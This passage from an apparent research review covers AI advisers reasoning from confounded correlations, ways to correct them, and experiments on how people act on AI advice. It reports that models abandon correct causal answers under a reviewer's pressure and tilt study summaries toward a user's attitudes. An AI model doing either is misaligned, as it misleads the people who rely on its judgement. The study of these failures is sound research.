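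The best penalty for advice depends on the stakes. In the earlier coaching example, acting on a genuine 24-point benefit gains $190 a person, and acting on the confounded figures loses $50 on average. Coaching is therefore worth recommending when the chance that the benefit is genuine exceeds 50/240, or about 21%. If a model won't recommend anything until it is 99% sure, the employer will miss many worthwhile programmes.

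### What a correction has to achieve

A correction should make an adviser recommend action less often on confounded evidence but not on randomised evidence. The eager adviser recommends coaching in 90% of randomised cases and 85% of confounded ones. If an instruction to be careful lowered these rates to 60% and 55%, a test with only confounded cases would show a 30-point improvement, but the adviser's evidence sensitivity would still be 5 points. If half the cases were confounded, the employer's average gain would fall from $64.25 to $43.25 a person, because the adviser would miss more good programmes.

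### A causal check before the recommendation

The easiest correction is to instruct the model to look for other explanations for a correlation before recommending anything. This makes answers a few sentences longer and should help a model that can recognise confounding but doesn't when asked for a plan.

The model restored caveats when Okumura asked it to reconsider, but that request came after the model had answered. Okumura notes that a proper test would give the instruction and the practical request together in a new conversation. Nobody has reported that test, or checked whether the instruction changes the recommendation as well as the caveats.

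The maze study by Okcu and colleagues gives some reason to put the check first. The model typically settled on a move about halfway through its reasoning, and nothing it wrote afterwards changed its preference. If planning works the same way, the model may use a check at the end only to defend its plan.

A challenge after the answer can also do harm. Let a be the share of first answers that are right, b the share of right answers that the model abandons, and g the share of wrong answers that it corrects. The share of right answers after the challenge is

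a(1 − b) + (1 − a)g

which is an improvement only if a is less than g / (g + b). When Chang told GPT-5.2 that its causal judgement was probably wrong, it abandoned 12.7% of its right answers and corrected 64.9% of its wrong ones. At these rates, a challenge helps only a model that starts below about 84% accuracy. GPT-5.2 started at 87.8% and got slightly worse, while GPT-3.5 improved from 61.8% to 87.2%. A neutral instruction at the start would probably cause fewer such reversals, but the better the adviser already is, the less room there is for the check to help.

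### A separate reviewer

In Chang's Recursive Causal Audit, a second model reviews the answer without access to the correct answer. It rejects an answer that contradicts its own reasoning, leaves out required parts or merely repeats the user's belief. The original model then tries again, with instructions to be more sceptical and, if it keeps failing, to explain its reasoning in more detail.

This reviewer would catch an adviser that mentions exercise as a likely explanation and then recommends coaching anyway. But if exercise never came up in the adviser's reasoning, that reasoning might be consistent and pass. A reviewer should therefore also judge whether the evidence supports the recommendation.

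A review can make a model less cautious. Before the audit, GPT-5.2 answered 92% of a set of counterfactual questions with "conditional", meaning that the answer depended on missing information. With the audit, it gave that answer less often and moved closer to accepting valid claims and rejecting invalid ones. Chang didn't test which part of the procedure caused the change. The newer models needed an average of 1.8 retries per question, and each retry requires another answer and another review.

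A poor reviewer can give false reassurance. Chang and Geng (2026) found in *RAudit* that Claude 3.5 Sonnet seemed to respond sensibly to criticism when GPT-4o was the reviewer. Using GPT-5.2 as the reviewer, at about 17 times the cost, showed that Claude often gave in to pressure. Stern criticism raised the rate at which GPT-3.5 abandoned correct answers by 14.8%, with no gain in accuracy. Models abandoned correct answers 30.1% of the time on causal questions and 2.1% of the time in mathematics. If an adviser gives up sound causal judgements that easily, a reviewer who objects to everything could make its advice worse.

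Okumura proposes using one model to write the plan and another to check its causal claims, but has not tested this. The checking model might do better if it saw only the evidence and the recommendation, without the user's request for a persuasive pitch. Its test cases should include sound trials, since a model asked only to find flaws may report them even where there are none.

### A required statement of how the data arose

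Another option is to make the adviser complete a sentence such as "Staff had coaching because…" before it recommends anything. The correct ending is "they signed up" in the confounded version of the case and "a computer picked them" in the randomised version. If the prompt doesn't give the reason, the adviser has to write "not stated" and ask.

This is more specific than an instruction to be careful, because the same sentence gives a reason for doubt in one case and for confidence in the other. It takes little effort, and a reviewer can check it against the prompt more easily than judge the advice as a whole.

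Geng and colleagues use a similar standard in their benchmark. A model that declines to accept a claim gets no credit if its only reason is a general remark such as "more research is needed". The strictest version of Chang's audit also requires the model to list the variables, sketch the causal structure, state its assumptions and explain what evidence would change its answer. But neither study isolates the effect of such a statement, so there is little evidence for this correction.

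An adviser could also fill in the sentence correctly and then ignore it, just as models name a confounder and still accept the claim. Or it could be too rigid and always advise against acting when people chose for themselves whether to take part. A small company should act on the correlation, for example, when coaching costs $5 and the employer can rule out harm. The adviser should therefore state the consequences of a mistake as well as how the data arose.

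### Computed adjustment

If the user supplies the raw data, the adviser can write a program to apply the adjustment formula. With the coaching records, a program that adjusts for prior exercise would correctly find no effect. Running code also helped the stronger models in CausalPitfalls.

The program can't determine what to adjust for, though. Suppose the employer recorded age but not exercise, and age is unrelated to both coaching and health. The program would report a 24-point benefit "adjusted for age", with a 95% confidence interval from about 18 to 30 points. This estimate looks more rigorous than the raw comparison but is just as wrong.

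It would help to report how strong a hidden confounder would have to be to explain the correlation. In the coaching example, exercise could explain all 24 points because it was 60 points more common among those who joined and raised the chance of good health by 40 points. An employer who knows that mostly keen exercisers signed up will find a confounder that strong plausible. If nobody can think of a trait nearly that strong, the adviser should give the correlation more weight.

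Researchers can check a model's calculations against known answers, but the checks are imperfect. *CausalVerify* (2026) compares models' causal analyses with fixed reference calculations, using a judge model to find the estimated effect in each answer. In 44 answers where a human found an effect to compare, the human and the judge agreed on its value in 40 and on whether the answer should pass in 39.

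The larger limitation is that computed adjustment needs individual records. Someone who has only read a news article about a supplement doesn't have any.

### A-CBO and its theorem

*Why LLMs Fail at Causal Discovery and How Interventional Agents Escape* proposes leaving the final causal judgement to a separate program. In its method, Agentic Causal Bayesian Optimization (A-CBO), a language model first suggests several causal diagrams that might fit the correlations. The program then picks a yes/no question to which the diagrams imply different answers, such as "Would health change if the employer assigned coaching?" The model answers three times, and the program takes the majority answer.

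Next, the program updates the probability of each diagram. It assumes that 10% of the answers are wrong, so a diagram that predicted the answer becomes nine times as likely relative to one that didn't. Two equally likely diagrams would move to 90% and 10% after one answer, and to about 99% and 1% after a second answer favoring the same diagram. The program repeats this up to 20 times and chooses the most probable diagram.

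On Corr2Cause, A-CBO raised the F1 score of the open model GLM-5.1 from 34.2% to 93.2%, and that of the much older LLaMA-7B from 26.8% to 72.6%. It also did far better than fine-tuned models on a new test with 7 to 24 variables. That result is hard to interpret because the paper describes every correct answer on the test as "no", but its dataset statistics list between 16% and 46% as "yes". If they are all "no", a program that always answered "no" would get a perfect score.

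The paper also has a theorem about why a model fails when asked to pick the diagram directly. It treats the model as a scoring rule and shows that two answers with similar internal representations must get similar scores:

difference in scores ≤ Bκ√(2δ)

Here B limits the size of the rule's weights, κ limits the size of the representations, and δ measures how much the two representations differ in direction. If B and κ are both 1, the rule's outputs can differ by at most 0.2 when δ is 0.02, and by at most 0.02 when δ is 0.0002. Two large diagrams that differ by a single arrow have almost identical descriptions, so the rule can barely distinguish them.

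The inequality is correct, but it limits real language models only if training leaves their internal representations almost unchanged, and ordinary training can change them. In the paper's results, a LLaMA-7B scored 92% on Corr2Cause after fine-tuning, so training can evidently overcome this limit, at least on small diagrams.

A further theorem concerns how quickly A-CBO finds the right diagram. With n candidates and an error rate of η, it promises success within

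T = ⌈log n / log((1 − η)/η)⌉

rounds, with a probability of at least 1 − nη^T. The brackets mean rounding up. The intuition is sound, since each informative and correct answer multiplies the odds in favour of the true diagram.

The formula can't be right. With 64 candidates and a 1% error rate, it gives at least a 36% chance of finding the right diagram after one question. But a yes/no answer has only two results, so it can lead to the right choice for at most 2 of 64 equally likely diagrams, or about 3%. The proof wrongly assumes that each question separates the true diagram from all the others at once. Even with perfect answers, identifying one diagram among 64 takes at least six questions.

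For advice, it matters more that A-CBO never runs an experiment. Its "interventions" are questions to the language model, and the theorem assumes that the model answers them correctly more than half the time. But the employer is trying to find out whether assigning coaching would change health. If the correlation doesn't settle this, asking the model up to 60 times adds no evidence. A model that wrongly predicts a benefit from coaching could give the same answer each time, and A-CBO's confidence in that answer would keep rising.

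The paper's main example, which contrasts a chain, A → B → C, with a fork, A ← B → C, has this problem. Both diagrams imply that A and C are correlated overall and unrelated once B is held fixed, so observational data cannot separate them. The paper correctly calls them observationally equivalent, but in one place it states that they are not Markov equivalent, which would mean that they imply different patterns of correlation. A-CBO would still return whichever diagram the model's answers favoured. The risk is therefore overconfidence more than over-caution, and a version for advice should report when several diagrams still fit the data.

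*Active Causal Experimentalist (ACE)* (Cooper and Velasquez, 2026) also separates the language model from the inference, but it uses outcomes from a simulated system instead of the model's opinions. A small language model proposes interventions, the system returns results, and another program estimates the effects. In a five-variable system, ACE's median total error was 0.61, compared with 1.99 for a standard method of choosing experiments under the same intervention budget. However, ACE needs the correct causal diagram from the start. It also tries four candidate interventions on the simulated system before choosing one, and an employer would have to run four trials to do the same.

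## What users do with advice based on correlations

Bad advice does harm only when somebody acts on it. If an adviser recommends coaching because staff who joined were healthier than staff who didn't, users may doubt that it works or decide not to buy it. Those who buy it get the effect coaching actually has, regardless of what the adviser told them.

Researchers have tested how information and advice change people's beliefs and choices, but mostly in separate experiments. The experiments on AI advice used questions unrelated to correlation and causation. Only the experiments on rival causal explanations, described first below, paid participants according to the true effect of the action they chose.

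### Choosing between rival causal explanations

In *Choice with Competing Models*, Ambuehl and Thysen (2025) paid 414 people at a Zurich laboratory to choose between two advisers who explained the same data differently. Participants had to decide how much to invest to earn a bonus. There were also two coloured counters, each of which might be a cause of the bonus, an effect of it, or a step between the investment and the bonus.

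The two advisers put the counters in different places. Each recommended an investment and predicted what the participant would earn by following either adviser. In each of the 14 main rounds, only one adviser was right, and participants earned the actual yield of the investment they chose.

Participants could check the advisers against 18 charts of correlations. For example, if an adviser claims that investing raises the bonus only by raising the red counter, investment and bonus should be unrelated among cases with the same red count. If a chart shows that they still rise together, the adviser is wrong.

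The average participant followed the right adviser in 10 of the 14 rounds, compared with 7 for someone guessing. From the pattern of choices, Ambuehl and Thysen estimate that about three fifths of participants could use all the relevant correlations, apart from occasional lapses. Another 24% used only some of them and 17.5% used none. Tripling the stakes didn't improve the choices, so the people who failed were probably trying but couldn't spot the errors.

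When participants couldn't tell who was right, most guessed or played safe. Only about 4% of all participants followed the adviser who promised the most money. In a later part of the experiment, without the charts or the causal explanations, a third did. The advisers' earnings predictions in that part were confusing, and participants had to read one adviser's prediction to learn what they would earn if the other was wrong. When the screen listed both possible payoffs next to each choice, the share who followed the bigger promise fell to about a tenth. An AI adviser could likewise tell the employer what coaching will cost if it doesn't work.

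These results are encouraging, but the experiment did not include confounding, the problem that matters most for the coaching decision. Nothing in the system affected the size of the investment, so the chart of investment against bonus showed the investment's true effect. Participants could have chosen well by following that correlation, though few did, as they opened the chart in only 26% of rounds. An employer who follows the correlation between coaching and health will make a mistake. The experiment shows that many people can check a causal story against data, but not that they would think of exercise as the reason coached staff are healthier.

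### Why the 2024 draft was less encouraging

An earlier version, Ambuehl and Thysen (2024), in *Choosing between Causal Interpretations*, gave a much gloomier picture, especially of people outside universities.

| | Students, 2024 draft | US general sample, 2024 draft | Zurich participants, 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Could use all the relevant correlations | Nearly 40% | 5% | About 58% |
| Used no correlations effectively | 45% | 75% | 17.5% |
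| Followed the most attractive promise | 15% | Over 40% | 4% |

The 2025 figures come from a new experiment with new participants. In the earlier experiment, the advisers didn't predict what people would earn by following the rival, which Ambuehl and Thysen think may have made big promises more tempting. About a third of the students in that experiment also sometimes chose an adviser because the causal model was more complex or, less often, because it was simpler. In the new experiment, the two models in each round had the same shape and differed only in which counter went where, so nobody could choose by complexity.

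More people could use the data in 2025, which is harder to explain because the earlier participants had more help. Their screens highlighted the charts on which the advisers disagreed and explained some of what each model implied. The participants and rounds also differed, and nobody has compared the two designs directly.

The 2025 version has no general population sample, so it doesn't overturn the 5% figure. Its participants spent at least 75 minutes in a laboratory, earned about $60 on average, and had to open two charts during the instructions. In online pilot studies, more than 80% of people never opened a chart. Someone who asks a chatbot about a supplement is probably more like the pilot participants than the laboratory ones, and usually has no charts or rival adviser to consult.

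### Reading causally worded research

Users often read about a correlation in a summary that already describes it as an effect. Silicon Canals reports that Isch, Dörr and colleagues classified 194,631 social science articles based on data from a single point in time, and found that 46% used causal language about their results in the title or abstract. The study was published in *Nature Human Behaviour* in August 2026.

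They then gave each of 1,105 American adults with at least a bachelor's degree one of 28 real abstracts. One group saw the original, and a second saw a version that described only associations. A third saw the original plus a note that the study was cross-sectional and couldn't establish causality on its own. A fourth saw the original, the note and feedback, labelled as coming from AI, about problems in interpreting the study. Afterwards, readers summarised the findings in their own words.

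| What readers saw | Readers | Summaries with causal language |
|---|---|---|
| Original abstract | 216 | 71.3% |
| Original with methods note | 229 | 64.2% |
| Original with methods note and "AI" feedback | 202 | 59.4% |
| Associations-only version | 240 | 49.6% |

All three changes made readers less likely to agree that the study provided causal evidence. The paper's abstract, which Marginal Revolution's *Overreaching causal language in the social sciences* reprints, reports effects of −0.4 for the note (95% confidence interval −0.56 to −0.19) and −0.3 for the associational wording (−0.43 to −0.07). But on average, readers in every group still leaned towards agreeing. The note didn't significantly reduce causal language in readers' summaries, although the other two changes did.

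None of the three changes significantly affected readers' answers to the most important question for advice, which was whether altering the supposed cause would alter the outcome. The changes affected how readers judged the evidence, but apparently not what they believed about the world.

The caveats had little to correct, so this doesn't show that caveats are useless. A comparison with another 218 people, who answered the same question before reading anything, suggests that the abstracts themselves had shifted beliefs only slightly. Advice about an unfamiliar supplement could change a user's beliefs much more, which would give a caveat more to correct. The readers also had no decision to make, so the results don't show what they would have done.

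Many people may miss the difference between correlational and causal wording. *Communicating research findings* reports that many readers saw no major difference between "predicts", "increased with" and "affects", although the study used a convenience sample and only three topics. Users may therefore take "coaching is associated with better health" to mean much the same as "coaching improves health". An adviser would probably be clearer if it wrote that the staff who joined the coaching already exercised more.

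Language models can make a study's wording more causal before the user sees it. Isch and colleagues found that GPT-4.1 used causal language in 99.3% of its summaries of the original abstracts, and in 41.7% when the methods note was included. In a follow-up with five models, summaries contained more unhedged causal claims than the abstracts did when the prompt asked for plain language or the study's real-world significance. A request for caution lowered the rate to 5% on average. According to the University of Pennsylvania's *Narrative License* page, models can also change their summaries to suit the user's attitudes, so an employer who is keen on coaching might get a more favourable account of the same study.

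### Causal information in everyday decisions

Even accurate causal information can lead people to make worse choices. In *How causal information affects decisions*, Zheng, Marsh and colleagues (2020) asked 1,718 people how a new college student could best avoid gaining weight. The options were a half-hour walk every weekend, a healthy diet, avoiding friends and watching less TV. Of those given no extra information, 88.8% chose the diet, which the researchers counted as correct, compared with 82.7% of those who read a text about the causes of weight gain and 80.1% of those who saw the same information in a diagram.

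On a question about managing type 2 diabetes, a diagram had the opposite effect, raising the share of correct answers from 69.9% to 86.6% among people who didn't have diabetes. Zheng and colleagues suggest that causal information helps people with unfamiliar topics but conflicts with their existing beliefs about familiar ones.

Both results held up with new participants, and confidence followed the same pattern. The diagram lowered the share of people who were very confident from 83% to 70% on the weight question and raised it from 42% to 69% on the diabetes question.

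Familiarity may not be the whole explanation, because the diabetes diagram was also simpler. A better test compares people with and without diabetes on the same question. Among those with diabetes, eight of 13 answered correctly without the diagram and five of 10 with it, but with so few people this difference could easily be due to chance.

In *Causal information changes how we reason*, Kleinberg, Leone and colleagues (2025) asked 337 people four questions about weight, retirement savings and diabetes. Participants were right 61.6% of the time without causal information, 53.5% when given it as text and 50.1% when given it as a diagram. Their explanations help to show why, as many people thought about side effects, their own preferences, or how easy an action would be to keep up. One considered a healthy diet the hardest option because it takes daily effort, while another considered it one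 of the easier ones.

Some of the "wrong" answers may therefore have been sensible. One question also has a doubtful answer key. In it, a man with high blood pressure wants to reduce his risk of diabetes, and the answer marked correct is to take blood pressure medication, because high blood pressure puts him at risk. But that alone doesn't establish that lowering his blood pressure would reduce the risk.

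The researchers decided at random who got the information, so the fall in accuracy still needs explaining. People whose beliefs partly matched the text did particularly badly, perhaps because they struggled to combine the two. Kleinberg and colleagues also cite an earlier experiment in which people decided better when they saw only the relevant part of a causal model. This gives an adviser reason to mention the one confounder that matters rather than diagram everything that affects employees' health. Both studies used hypothetical choices, though, and people may think harder about their own health or savings.

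### When AI answers replace "I don't know"

An employer who doesn't know whether coaching works can put off buying it. *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro, 2026) reports five experiments on whether access to an AI makes people less willing to leave a question open. In these experiments, 3,132 people answered six questions about small visual details in films, such as the colour of a turtle in a cartoon. The researchers chose details that the AI would almost always get wrong.

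In the first experiment, people without the AI declined to answer 36% of the questions, while people who could consult it declined 6%. The same pattern appeared in the other experiments, including one in which the AI's answer appeared without anyone asking for it. In the experiment that measured confidence, access to the AI raised it from 30 to 76 on a 100-point scale when no money was at stake.

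Financial incentives improved accuracy slightly in one experiment, in which participants gained 10 cents for each correct answer, lost 10 cents for each wrong one, and saw a reminder of this with every question.

| With money at stake | Without AI | With AI |
|---|---|---|
| Declined to answer | 41% | 8% |
| Correct | 27% | 16% |
| Wrong | 32% | 76% |
| Average result over six questions | Lost 3 cents | Lost 36 cents |

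Participants' reliance on the AI may have been reasonable, since someone who has mostly had good answers from chatbots might reasonably expect one to know more about a film than they do. Marcoccia and colleagues argue that it can't have been sensible delegation because the AI's answers were usually wrong, but participants had no obvious way of knowing that. The experiments show that a confident answer can lead people to abandon justified doubt and make a mistake, but not how people respond when the AI expresses doubt, as a good adviser would about the coaching figures.

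People can learn to distrust a bad adviser if they find out when it was wrong. In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (Jones, Wong and colleagues, 2026), participants discussed questions about science, probability and logic with a language model that argued for an assigned answer. When they learned the correct answer after each conversation, an assistant that had always been right persuaded them 67% of the time, and one that had always been wrong persuaded them 21% of the time. Without this feedback, the assistant that had always been right persuaded them 38% of the time, and the one that had always been wrong 48%.

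Users who act on a correlation rarely get such clear feedback, and the feedback they do get can mislead them. Suppose the employer follows the adviser and keeps offering voluntary coaching in the world where coaching does nothing. At the end of the next year, 62% of those who joined and 38% of those who didn't are again in good health, because exercisers still sign up more often. The employer may well conclude that the adviser was right and trust it more next time.

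### Overriding good and bad advice

Users also reject advice, and they are not very good at choosing when to do so. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (Mishra, Holstein and colleagues, 2026), 240 people judged whether the prices of used cars were reasonable or too high. They saw each car's photographs and specifications, along with advice from an AI that was right 75% of the time. They rejected correct advice in 20.8% of all trials and wrong advice in 9.7%.

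Participants rejected 39% of the AI's wrong advice (9.7 out of 25) and about 28% of its correct advice (20.8 out of 75), so they had some ability to tell the two apart. But because the AI was right three times as often as it was wrong, they still rejected more correct advice than wrong advice in total. They made the right decision in 64% of trials, and would have been right in 75% if they had always agreed with the AI.

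Mishra and colleagues also showed some people one verdict based on the photographs and another based on the specifications, with an explanation for each. Compared with people who saw only the overall verdict, they accepted correct advice more often (77% against 68%) but rejected wrong advice less often (35% against 44%). The second difference could be due to chance, but there was no sign that the extra detail helped people spot the AI's mistakes.

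Having an AI adviser explain itself may not fix bad advice. A well-explained recommendation to buy coaching might persuade more employers whether or not the evidence supports it. However, the study's participants received a fixed payment, so they had little reason to examine the AI's reasoning closely. The explanations they saw were also about the price of a car, and a specific warning about how the data arose might be more useful.

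### A trial of the whole chain

A full test would give people AI advice based on a confounded correlation, record what they believe and do, and pay them according to the true effect of their choice. None of the experiments above does all of this. Charles and Kendall came close. They found that people passed on causal mistakes through written advice, but the advisers in their study were human.

Such a trial can use the coaching case. Each participant decides whether to buy coaching for one employee. As before, coaching costs $50 and good health is worth $1,000, though the researchers could pay a hundredth of these amounts. Everyone sees that 62% of coached staff and 38% of uncoached staff were in good health. Half the participants read that a computer picked who got coaching, and the other half read that staff signed up themselves. The researchers then randomly assign each participant to one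 of four arms.

| Arm | Advice on the randomised figures | Advice on the confounded figures |
|---|---|---|
| No advice | None | None |
| Correlation-following | Buy coaching | Buy coaching |
| Caveated | Buy coaching, though the figures may not show that it works | The same |
| Evidence-sensitive | Buy coaching | Don't buy coaching on this evidence |

The caveat appears in both versions so that the trial can show whether users apply it only where it fits.

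The researchers choose the true effect of coaching in advance. Let V be the average payoff from buying it, u₀ the share of people who buy without advice, and u₁ the share who buy with it. The advice changes the average payoff per user by

(u₁ − u₀) × V

In the world where coaching lowers the chance of good health by 10 percentage points, V is −$150. If 60% of people buy coaching with the advice and 45% buy it without the advice, the adviser costs an average of $22.50 per user (0.15 × $150).

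That is the worst of the three possibilities that fit the confounded figures. If all three are equally likely, buying loses $50 on average, and the same advice costs $7.50 per user. If the figures come from a trial, buying gains $190 on average, so an adviser that raised uptake by the same 15 points would gain each user an average of $28.50. These invented figures show that the result could depend heavily on the mix of cases.

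| Arm | Buy on randomised figures | Buy on confounded figures | Average payoff, half of cases confounded |
|---|---|---|---|
| No advice | 55% | 45% | $41.00 |
| Correlation-following | 70% | 60% | $51.50 |
| Caveated | 55% | 50% | $39.75 |
| Evidence-sensitive | 70% | 25% | $60.25 |

Here the correlation-following adviser is better than no advice because it persuades more people to buy coaching that works. The caveat prevents some bad purchases but also some good ones, and leaves users slightly worse off than with no advice. If nine in ten cases were confounded, users would lose an average of $13.70 with the correlation-following adviser and $9.80 with no advice, but would still gain $2.05 with the evidence-sensitive adviser.

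Real advisers are less consistent than the one in the evidence-sensitive arm, and users further weaken the effect of good advice by ignoring some of it. The discerning adviser described earlier recommends coaching in 90% of randomised cases and 20% of confounded ones. Suppose 70% of users buy coaching when the adviser recommends it and 25% when it doesn't. Uptake is then 65.5% in randomised cases and 34% in confounded ones. The adviser's evidence sensitivity is 70 points, but uptake differs by only 31.5 points.

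Researchers should tell participants that their bonus depends on how their decision turns out. They shouldn't mention causal effects, because that would hint at the problem. After participants choose, the researchers can ask how many employees out of 100 would be in good health if everyone had coaching, and how many if nobody did. The answers would show whether a caveat failed because people didn't believe it or because they believed it and bought coaching anyway. Some participants may adjust their answers to justify their choice, so a separate group could answer the same questions without choosing.

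The number of participants needed depends on how the researchers calculate the bonus. If they draw a health outcome at random for each employee, luck would affect the bonus much more than the advice would. Detecting the $22.50 loss with 80% probability, at the usual 5% significance level, would then take about 7,800 people per arm. If the researchers instead pay the average result of each choice, as Ambuehl and Thysen did, about 170 per arm is enough. The full trial would need more, because it should cover many scenarios and compare several arms.

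### Testing advice on real decisions

In a laboratory, people make decisions about imaginary employees and know they are being studied. A company that runs a chatbot could instead randomly assign users to different versions of the adviser and ask them a few weeks later what they did. This would measure how often people follow the advice when the decision matters to them.

Measuring how advice affects users' health would be much harder than measuring uptake. If advice raises uptake by 15 points, and the action lowers the chance of good health by 10 points, the rates of good health among users with and without the advice differ by only 1.5 points. Detecting that difference would take about 17,000 users per group. Multiplying the change in uptake by the action's effect in an existing randomised trial is more practical, but assumes that the action has the same effect on people persuaded by the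 adviser as on the trial's participants.

It would also be unethical for researchers to give real users health advice they have good reason to think is wrong. News headlines would be a safer subject. Publishers routinely show different headlines for the same story to different readers and count the clicks, so they can quickly learn which one works better.

The preprint *Correlational estimates of language effects are biased and directionally unpredictable* uses more than 160,000 headline experiments, from Upworthy and 398 news outlets, to compare correlational and causal estimates of the effects of wording. As its title indicates, the correlational estimates can be wrong in either direction, so an editor couldn't correct them by expecting a smaller effect. Researchers could give editors advice based on either the correlations or the experiments and see which headlines they choose. A further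 experiment on each story would then show how many clicks the advice gained or lost.
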